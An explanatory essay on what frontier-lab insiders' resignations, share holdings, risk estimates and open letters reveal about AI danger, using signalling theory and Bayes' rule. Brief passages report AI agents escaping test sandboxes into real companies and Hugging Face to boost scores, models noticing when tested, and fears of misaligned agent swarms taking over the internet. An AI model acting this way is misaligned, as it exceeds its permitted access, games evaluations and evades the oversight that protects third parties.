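# What the Behavior of People Building Frontier AI Tells Outsiders About Risk

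## What outsiders can see, and how a choice becomes evidence

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models and are known as frontier labs. Some of their insiders, meaning current and former employees and executives, believe AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly even the death of everyone. That belief is hard to check from outside because the companies hold much of the relevant evidence. So outsiders look at who takes a job at a frontier lab, who resigns, who signs an open letter and who keeps their shares, and treat these choices as evidence of how dangerous AI is.

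The choices seem to point both ways, because the same companies employ people who say AI could kill everyone and who keep building it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Both were still on the staff when they wrote these posts, which Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The posts backed up a third researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned over the danger. The same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring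 well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model to date, three days before his warning, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

A person can hold both positions without contradiction. A researcher who expects the race to continue without them, and who thinks their work makes the outcome slightly safer, has a reason to stay however frightened they are. Critics say instead that the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them as incumbents. Axios reported that objection but thought it reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does.

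### What is visible and what is not

Outsiders see acts and statements. They rarely see the alternatives a person had, and a choice is hard to read without them.

| Act | What outsiders can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting pay | Advertised salary ranges, press reports of very large offers | The offers the person turned down |
| Keeping or selling equity | Trades by top officers and directors of listed companies | Trades by everyone else, and whether they were free to sell |
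| Joining | The new job | Who received an offer and refused it |
| Leaving | The departure, sometimes a stated reason | Other reasons, and the terms of the exit |
| Destination | The next employer | Which other doors were open |
| Signing a letter | The names on it | Who declined, and who never saw it |
| Giving a risk estimate | The number and the wording | What the person would say in private |
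| Silence | That no statement has appeared | Whether calm, loyalty, indifference or a contract explains it |

The contract in the last row is often a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a former employee to criticize the company.

Outsiders also lack private information, such as results from unreleased models. Within a week of releasing Astra, OpenAI disclosed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Until that announcement, outsiders who relied on Astra to judge the state of the technology would have underestimated it.

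A selection effect also distorts what outsiders see, because the people they can observe are not a random sample. Those most alarmed by AI may never have applied to a frontier lab, and those least alarmed may see no reason to post about it.

Even a public move can be hard to interpret. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she co-founded, saying that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. An outsider who knew only that she had left could have guessed almost any motive, including fear. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, which covered the move, lists the motives for such moves: money, equity before a stock market listing, access to computing power, influence over what gets built,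 ambition and ideological differences. Some researchers also worry that AI will soon automate their work, and want to sell their skills while pay is high.

### How a frontier lab pays people

Money matters here because employees can gain or give up a lot of it with each choice. Frontier labs pay a salary plus equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (Aspiriant, 2026), a financial adviser's guide for the company's staff, lists the usual forms: shares held outright, options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), restricted stock units (promises of shares at a later date) or a mixture. When Anthropic listed, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity in total (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, although the split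 was surely uneven.

Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule, and anyone who leaves loses whatever has not yet vested. Startups have for decades made new hires wait a year for the first 25% of a grant as a way to keep staff, according to Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December, and xAI made a similar change, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI's stated aim was to let new hires take risks without fearing they would be fired before their first equity vested.

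Because of these schedules, two people who resign with the same words and the same conviction may give up very different amounts of equity. A researcher who quit OpenAI five months after joining would have left with no equity under the old rule, but would keep some under the new one. At Anthropic the wait was six months in September 2026, so Coxon, who left after four, gave up his whole grant, as he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026).

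Employees who own shares also can't always sell them. A private company has no open market for its shares, so employees usually wait for a tender offer, an organized sale in which investors buy staff shares at a set price. In February 2026 Anthropic was preparing one that valued the company at $350 billion or more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). An employee who keeps her shares between such sales may be doing so only because she has no buyer.

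When a company lists on the stock market through an initial public offering (IPO), insiders normally sign a lock-up agreement, a promise not to sell their shares for a set period. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in *Initial public offerings lockup agreements*, gives 180 days as the usual length. Anthropic, which first offered shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), chose a staged version. Directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That was 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. Employees can sell another 35% after the company reports its annual results, and the founders can sell 29% of theirs about 180 days after the debut, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In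 $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). So an Anthropic researcher who in December 2026 still holds nine-tenths of the shares they had at the listing has shown nothing about their beliefs, because the lock-up forbids them to sell much more.

If employees did sell, outsiders would not learn of it either. Officers, directors and holders of more than 10% of a listed company must report trades in its shares to the SEC, usually within two business days, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Ordinary employees have no such duty. Outsiders can therefore see that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sold about 1.4% of his shares in the offering, but not whether the researchers who test the models sold any of theirs.

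### From an act to an inference

Economists have studied for decades what an observer can conclude from people's choices and statements, and this section relies mainly on three of their ideas.

Paul Samuelson proposed the idea behind revealed preference in 1938. He wanted a theory of consumers based on what they buy, without claims about what they think. If a shopper takes apples when pears cost the same, the shopper prefers apples. Outsiders go beyond this method when they infer beliefs as well as wants. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect sunshine or may not mind getting wet, and his choice alone does not show which.

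Michael Spence added costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but a degree is informative if able people can earn it with less effort than others. A used-car dealer who offers a long warranty sends the same kind of signal, since the warranty would ruin a dealer whose cars break down. A costly act is evidence of a belief only if someone without that belief would find it too costly. Giving up unvested shares is weaker evidence if the person already has a fortune or a better offer elsewhere.

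*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyzes cheap talk, meaning statements a speaker can make without penalty whether they are true or false. Cheap talk can still carry information, and how much depends on how closely the interests of speaker and listener match. A passenger has no reason to give a taxi driver the wrong address. An estate agent who says this is a good time to buy would probably have said so in any month, so the buyer learns little. In the model, as interests diverge, only vaguer messages remain credible, and past a certain point the listener does best to ignore the speaker.

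An employee risks little by posting a risk estimate, except perhaps annoying the employer, so the estimate is weak evidence of what the employee believes. Company warnings are harder to judge. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in the filing for its share sale, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. But as Direct Message News points out in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity."* (2026), securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, so the warning was not voluntary. Readers also disagreed about its strength. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, ranked the risk factors among the most extreme in the history of IPOs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company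 had played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Both can be right, because the language is extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with what Anthropic's own researchers had posted seven weeks before. Insiders word their views for an audience, so an outsider who reads only one version will misjudge how strongly they hold them.

Bayes' rule puts all of this on one scale. In its odds form it runs:

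posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what an outsider gives a hypothesis before seeing an act, and the posterior odds are what they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the act is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take an outsider who starts at odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain prominent researcher would resign in protest within the year with probability 30% if the risk is serious and 10% if it is not. The researcher resigns:

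likelihood ratio = 30% ÷ 10% = 3  
posterior odds = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of about 43%

If the researcher had stayed, the ratio would have been 70% ÷ 90%, or about 0.8, and the outsider should have lowered their estimate from 20% to about 16%. Staying is also evidence, but it is weaker here because the researcher would probably have stayed in either case. If the outsider thought a resignation was equally likely whether or not the risk was serious, the ratio would be 1, and a resignation should not change their estimate, even if the letter was dramatic.

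Danger leads to a resignation only through several steps, which the two probabilities in that ratio don't show. The danger has to appear in something the researcher can observe, the researcher has to read it correctly, and the resulting belief has to outweigh pay, loyalty and every other reason to stay. If any step fails, the ratio moves toward 1.

### Danger, conduct and commercial prospects

An act can be strong evidence and still be evidence about something other than the danger of AI. Three subjects are easy to run together:

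- **Danger from the technology:** the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, whichever company builds it. This is what "risk" means here when it stands alone.
- **The conduct of one company:** whether it keeps its promises, tests its models properly and treats its staff and the public honestly.
- **The company's commercial prospects:** whether its shares will be worth more or less in future.

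Hubinger keeps the first two apart in his post. He put the danger above 10% and also said he believed that Anthropic was trying its best. The New York legislator Alex Bores's complaint was of the second kind: he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. His charge is about honesty and lobbying, and it could be fair even if the models were harmless.

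Share sales are mostly evidence about the third. Investors dislike seeing insiders sell early because it may show weak confidence in the company's future performance, according to Cooley's *Early lock up releases overview and trends* (2025), a law firm's guide. Even that reading is uncertain, because the SEC's *Investor bulletin insider transactions forms 3 4 5* notes that insiders also sell to raise cash or to spread their savings over more than one company. Anthropic's shares closed below their offer price within four trading sessions, which can be explained without any fear of human extinction. A company's value as an investment doesn't show whether its products are safe, since it could make its shareholders very rich for some years while building something lethal.

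Outsiders who look at the same insiders reach four different views, depending on how large they think the likelihood ratios are and which of these subjects they take the behavior to concern:

1. Warnings and costly resignations show serious danger, because people rarely give up money and careers to raise an alarm they do not believe in, and these people have seen the technology up close.
2. Staying and holding shares shows that the fear is overstated, because thousands of well-informed people go on tying their working lives and their wealth to the labs.
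3. The same behavior fits almost any belief about risk, because a frightened researcher may stay to make AI safer and an unworried one may leave for a better job.
4. Resignations tell us about companies, not the technology, because people who quit in protest are mostly objecting to how their employer behaves.

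## The view that warnings and costly resignations show serious danger

People trust testimony more when it harms the witness, and the first view applies this to AI researchers. A researcher who publicly warns that AI may kill everyone is criticizing the product their salary depends on, and one who resigns to say so also gives up the salary. When colleagues who kept their jobs then agree with the person who left, it is harder to attribute the warning to a grudge or a nervous temperament.

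Employees of rival AI labs signed a joint statement in July 2026. Tyler Johnston, founder of an AI watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that the industry has many bitter rivalries, so such strong agreement "is a warning that we really ought to pay attention to" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

People give up less by agreeing with a warning than by resigning, though, so the view rests most heavily on people who gave something up by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon are the two clearest cases.

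### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and part of his job was to forecast how fast AI would progress. He had come from an AI safety organization, so he was already worried when he arrived, and he grew more worried there. He later told The New York Times he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2023 to "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman said he agreed, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". He told the newspaper he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

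OpenAI's exit papers at the time included a non-disparagement agreement, and employees who left without signing it risked losing even equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused to sign, saying he wanted to keep his ability to criticize the company. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million and wrote on the forum LessWrong that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists exposed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

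When he refused to sign, he expected to lose most of what his family owned. That expectation is evidence of what he believed, even if he lost nothing in the end. He could have resigned, signed and kept every share, but he was willing to give up the equity to be free to speak afterwards. Burnout, boredom or a better offer can't explain his refusal, because any of them would have led him to sign and leave. This makes his case clearer evidence than almost any other departure from a lab.

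His refusal is still imperfect evidence of danger. A stubborn person might refuse to be silenced on principle, however safe the technology. His stated reason also concerned OpenAI's behavior, not the danger of AI itself, although his 70% estimate suggests why that behavior mattered so much to him. And he was alarmed before he joined, so his alarm on leaving only partly reflects what he learned inside.

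### Jacob Coxon

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X that evening. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text. Researchers who improve this stage make models more capable. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

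A researcher who resigned from Anthropic accused both it and OpenAI of racing toward AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well and raced anyway because they thought no rival would act as responsibly as they would (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

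Coxon also denied that such warnings were a marketing stunt. People who build AI, he wrote, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that executives and senior researchers, if anything, toned down their language in the press and expressed fear in private (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026). According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a software blogger's account of the affair (paddo, 2026), he thought the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 on the most aggressive scenarios, which he thought the industry was on track for (HCAMag, *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'*).

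Coxon gave up his Anthropic grant after four months. It would have begun to vest two months later, in about November, the month the company's stock began trading. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Its reporters contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested.

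Coxon's job strengthens the signal. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) wrongly called him a former safety researcher, when he had spent three years making models more capable. Labs hire many of their safety researchers from among people who already worry about AI, so an outsider would expect alarm from them anyway. Coxon's resignation was harder to predict, and under Bayes' rule a surprising act can shift the odds further. But his job never included testing whether models are safe, and he has no special authority on how hard alignment is.

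Other facts weaken the signal, most of all that Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked for more than two and a half years. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares and reportedly hoped for a valuation above $1 trillion. So Coxon gave up one lab's shares while holding another's, whereas Kokotajlo expected to lose nearly everything. Coxon's remark about Anthropic's valuation doesn't address this. But he also attacked OpenAI, in one respect more harshly, accusing its staff of failing to grasp what was at stake. If his posts had scared investors, he would have been among the people who lost money. This counts against the cynical theory that he was damaging a rival of the company whose shares he owned.

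He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His warning was therefore more a prediction than a report of what he had seen. He thought that what he called excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. He did describe some things he had seen, such as models that notice when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". But the labs had already published examples of that, and the hacking incidents he mentioned were also public, so an outsider who followed the news could already have known most of his reasons.

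Coxon also left after only four months, so he had fewer ties to the company than a founder or a ten-year veteran. The Wall Street Journal quoted him in an exclusive 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. By September 13 his first post had 169 million views. Some people would give up a share grant for that kind of fame. paddo thinks the timing shows only a press embargo, which anyone who leaves with a message might arrange. That seems right, since the timing shows that Coxon planned his exit, and sincere people plan things too. He told ABC News that he hadn't hoped for any big response.

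The two men's sacrifices differ in kind. Kokotajlo risked nearly all his family's wealth to speak, and we know roughly how much that was. Coxon gave up a grant of unknown size and a career in the best-paid field of his generation, but he still had a financial cushion. Both acts would be odd for someone who thought the danger trivial, though Kokotajlo's is harder to explain without a belief that the danger is serious.

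### What his colleagues said

Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which people more senior than Coxon had already said much the same. After earlier resignations, the employees who stayed had mostly kept quiet, but this time they answered within a day, and several agreed with Coxon.

In the post that gave the estimate above 10%, Evan Hubinger wrote, "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

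Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a longer thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear that less responsible competitors would otherwise get ahead. He said they have no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He pointed to models from several developers that had recently hacked out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to. According to paddo, Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Two members of OpenAI's safety staff posted that they too thought the labs should slow down.

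In its official statement to CBS, Anthropic used much blander language than Hubinger's post, referring to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The difference fits Coxon's claim that people at the labs choose milder words for the press.

Coxon had claimed that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. The replies from Hubinger and Marks are about the best evidence one could have for that claim, because both build AI and were describing their own beliefs. After their posts, it became very hard to argue that nobody serious inside the labs takes extinction seriously. The replies are much weaker evidence that the belief is correct.

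The worked example above, which left an outsider at odds of 3 to 4 after one prominent resignation, gives a way to see how much weaker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a senior colleague would publicly agree with the person who left with probability 40% if the risk is serious and 20% if it is not. If the colleague had formed that opinion independently:

posterior odds = 3/4 × 2 = 3/2, a probability of 60%

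But Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company, on the same family of models, and had probably read many of the same arguments. Once an outsider knows that one of them is alarmed, the other's agreement is fairly likely whether or not the alarm is justified. Say the figures are 60% and 50%:

posterior odds = 3/4 × 1.2 = 0.9, a probability of about 47%

Without the colleague, the outsider's estimate would be 43%. Agreement among people who share an office and a reading list should move an outsider's estimate by a few percentage points, and outsiders can easily give it far too much weight.

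Both men also had a stake in the subject. They criticized their own employer's work shortly before the company sold shares to the public, which looks like testimony against interest, but someone who leads an alignment team and says that alignment is unsolved is also explaining why the team should exist. And Anthropic has presented itself from the start as the lab most concerned with safety, so an employee who voices fear is not breaking a taboo there.

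If Marks is right that more senior employees are more concerned, the case for this view is considerably stronger. Senior people usually see more of what the models can do and own more shares, so their concern is better informed and conflicts more with their financial interests. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's most senior people tend to have joined early, when the company was small and hired heavily from people who were already afraid of AI. Their greater concern would then mostly reflect who was hired early, not what they saw later. Marks gave an insider's impression without figures, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Coxon's remark about OpenAI's staff is a reason not to generalize that impression to other labs.

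### How high the estimates are

Few current employees besides Hubinger have put a number on the risk. One is Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of a "really, really bad outcome" at 25%, as Newell Street's *On AI Doom* recounts. That phrase covers more than extinction, and Amodei's estimate has no timeframe. Kokotajlo's 70%, which he gave after he had left, covers catastrophic harm as well as the destruction of humanity. The three people were therefore answering different questions, and their figures express how worried they are rather than a calculation from data.

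Supporters of the view can grant all of that, because their argument holds even if the estimates are far too high. Suppose Hubinger overestimates the danger tenfold and the true chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is just above 1%. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is still about 80 million lives. Nobody would license a reactor or an airliner with that much risk. To dismiss the warnings on this ground, an outsider has to think that the insiders are wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands. They could be, since people can be wildly wrong about events that have never happened, but showing it requires an argument about AI itself, and the uncertainty of the estimates isn't enough.

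### Dario Amodei's reply

Amodei answered within the week, publishing an essay on September 12. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo), and said on CBS, "We need to slow down."

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is the better guide to what he was agreeing to: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Two developments had convinced him. First, since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI had disclosed in July that AI agents had escaped onto the internet during a test of hacking skill and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to improve their scores. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable but equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet.

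His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for other labs.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
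3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities, so the two men agreed about the danger much more than about what to do. This made Amodei's agreement worthless to paddo, who said it "cost nothing and changed nothing". Coxon was kinder, telling ABC News that Amodei's essay was "a substantial step" toward the kind of slowdown he had in mind.

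The essay is stronger evidence of danger than paddo allows, but weaker than the headlines implied. Amodei has long warned about AI. In his November sequel, he dates his work on its risks to 2016, years before Anthropic existed, which counts against the theory that he invented his fears to sell shares. But outsiders can learn little about the danger this year from a warning he would have given in any year. The change in his position is more informative. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, and that he had now changed his mind. Most of the events he cites are publicly known, so outsiders can examine them directly. Still, he can see unreleased models, and it is some evidence of danger that he found those events alarming enough to call for a slowdown just before his company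 went public.

The chief executive also had few good alternatives that week. His own head of alignment science had just endorsed the man who resigned, and contradicting them both would have started a public quarrel inside the company weeks before its share sale. He risked little by saying what he did, but having evaluators inside the company may be a greater risk, because they can catch it breaking a promise.

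In November, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic, acting alone, would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a plan to drive through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90, when the right thing to do was stop the car. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. If a runaway process took six more generations of Anthropic's models, an assumption he considers optimistic, the waits would total 12 weeks.

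A company that waits 14 days per model shows only that it is worried enough to accept that delay. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, and a lab that expects rivals to keep going might refuse to do more even if its leaders were very frightened. Still, the sacrifice is small compared with the fear he describes, so an outsider who trusts sacrifices more than words should give it little weight.

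### "Pacing the Frontier"

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, a much larger group signed a milder warning. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28, is a short statement by employees of frontier AI companies. The signers see "a real risk" that AI, once it automates AI research, will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time". They write that no company or country will slow down alone because the competition is too intense, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once.

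Their single request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The count rose quickly. There were 1,171 names on a copy of the page from July 29, and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. That is the latest exact figure; in September Nolan still put the total at more than 1,300. The signers include:

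- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei; his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann; and Jan Leike
- **OpenAI:** Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer
- **Google and Google DeepMind:** Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI
- **Newer companies:** John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence

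These people decide what gets built at companies that compete fiercely for staff and customers. No earlier warning from inside the industry had come from so many of them together.

But the request is narrow. The signers don't call for a pause or an immediate slowdown, propose a legal limit on training, or name a level of capability at which a slowdown should begin. The statement doesn't mention extinction or give a probability. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the ability to slow down later, with a third party in charge. Someone could comfortably sign that whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 50%.

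Most people who work at frontier labs did not sign the statement. Even if all 1,324 signers had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only a quarter of its roughly 5,300 employees with equity, and they came from several companies. Some of those who didn't sign may never have seen the statement, and some may have thought it too weak, so their missing signatures don't show that they are unworried. But the statement doesn't show what the typical employee thinks either.

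### What a signature costs

The more serious objection is that employees risked nothing by signing. Signing a petition against the boss's wishes is risky, but here the bosses had signed too. Altman told reporters that slowing down as models grow more capable was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause almost two months earlier. Signing probably pleased management at either company, and an ambitious employee with no fear of AI might have signed for that reason.

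A long list of signatures can be weak evidence of serious danger. Suppose that, when the company approves, an employee signs with probability 30% if the danger is serious and 20% if it is not. Each signature then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If signatures were independent, 20 of them would give a combined ratio of about 3,300, enough to make a skeptic nearly certain of serious danger. That conclusion would be too strong, because the signatures have causes in common, such as the company's approval, a colleague who passed the link around, and a summer of alarming news. Past the first few dozen, each extra name adds almost no evidence about the danger, though it does add some about how widely the staff will say such things in public.

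Supporters of the view have two decent answers. The first is that the employers agreed despite having a reason not to. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position doesn't normally want its chief scientist to say that its main product might slip out of human control. This answer is only partly convincing, because the signers requested limits that would bind everybody. Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but does best for itself by racing whatever the others do. A frightened lab in that position would ask the government to restrain everyone, but so would an unafraid lab that wanted to keep its lead. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and of trying to capture the regulators, and the statement doesn't disprove them.

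Seventy-six of the signers also added comments in a personal capacity, and some went well beyond the agreed text. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Matthew Rahtz of Google, who has spent three years measuring what AI systems can do, wrote that the recent pace of progress had still been "a shock". Management had not asked for anything that strong. An outsider can learn more from a comment like Gao's than from a hundred signatures alone, because an employee who only wanted to please the boss would have signed without commenting.

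Schulman gave a different reason for signing, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that some way of coordinating may be needed. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it and knows that the others do too. An employee who is privately afraid but thinks colleagues are not will tend to keep quiet, and a public list of more than a thousand names removes that reason for silence. Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people rush to admit what they already thought once they see others do it. The July statement probably made Hubinger's and Marks's posts in September easier to write, which makes each post a weaker signal of its author's concern. It also suggests that some people were afraid in earlier years but kept quiet.

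Resigning demands a greater sacrifice than signing a statement. An employee can sign in a minute, alongside the chief executive, and keep their job and all their shares. A person who resigns loses their pay, any unvested equity, their access to the models and any say in how the company uses them. That last loss may matter more than the money to someone who took the job to make AI safer. Coxon both signed and resigned. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, he and Amodei signed the same statement in July. Six weeks later, Coxon had resigned and Amodei was still running the company. An outsider could not have told from the statement which of them would leave.

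## The view that staying and holding shares shows the fear is overstated

Coxon's posts reached an enormous audience, but thousands of people who do the same kind of work stayed in their jobs. People who hold this view argue that far more would have left if the danger were as great as he says. Those who stayed understand the technology as well as he does. They could find other work within weeks, and many already have enough money never to work again. Other people compete to join them, and when investors offer to buy employees' shares, the employees often choose to keep them.

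An engineer may say that AI could kill everyone and then accept a four-year share grant from the company that builds it. People who hold this view treat the grant as better evidence of how afraid the engineer is. They needn't think the engineer is lying, because people often profess beliefs that they don't act on. A man may tell a pollster that floods will probably wreck his street within ten years and then buy the house next door at full price. He may mean what he said, but an insurer would give more weight to the purchase.

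This argument has an advantage over the argument from resignations because it covers all employees. Outsiders know of Kokotajlo and Coxon because they did something unusual, so the people who stay are a better guide to what a typical employee believes. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its hires for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. The lab whose leaders talk most about catastrophe therefore had the highest retention of the three. Hearing about the danger at work evidently doesn't drive many people away, though it may attract people who want to do something about it.

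### Who argues that the fear is overstated

Most of the prominent skeptics say less about who stays than about how the warnings benefit the companies. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, named this pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that takes its promoters' claims about its power for granted. He wrote that such critics "retain the picture of extraordinary change" but replace the promised benefits with dangers. Vinsel was mainly attacking academics and journalists, but a company can also promote its own technology and criticize it in this way.

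The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar charge against the AI industry. In a 2023 article for Scientific American, they asked readers to focus on wrongful arrests, surveillance and other present harms instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Their book *The AI Con* (2025) argues that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world share the same exaggerated view of what it can do.

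Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work behind modern AI, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that fears of an existential threat were "complete B.S." In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to automate an espionage campaign. When a US senator reacted with alarm, LeCun replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the established companies. A month earlier David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

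LeCun's case rests on the technical judgment that large language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, which does not depend on whether Anthropic's researchers stay or resign. Both that judgment and the broader charge that labs exaggerate what their models can do have become harder to defend since an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem. LeCun also had an interest of his own. Strict safety rules would have threatened Meta's practice of releasing its models' weights for anyone to use, and he has since founded an AI company.

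### What the jobs pay

In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that summer that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years, after he turned down roughly half as much. According to The Wall Street Journal, Meta also offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch refused the offer but joined Meta in October.

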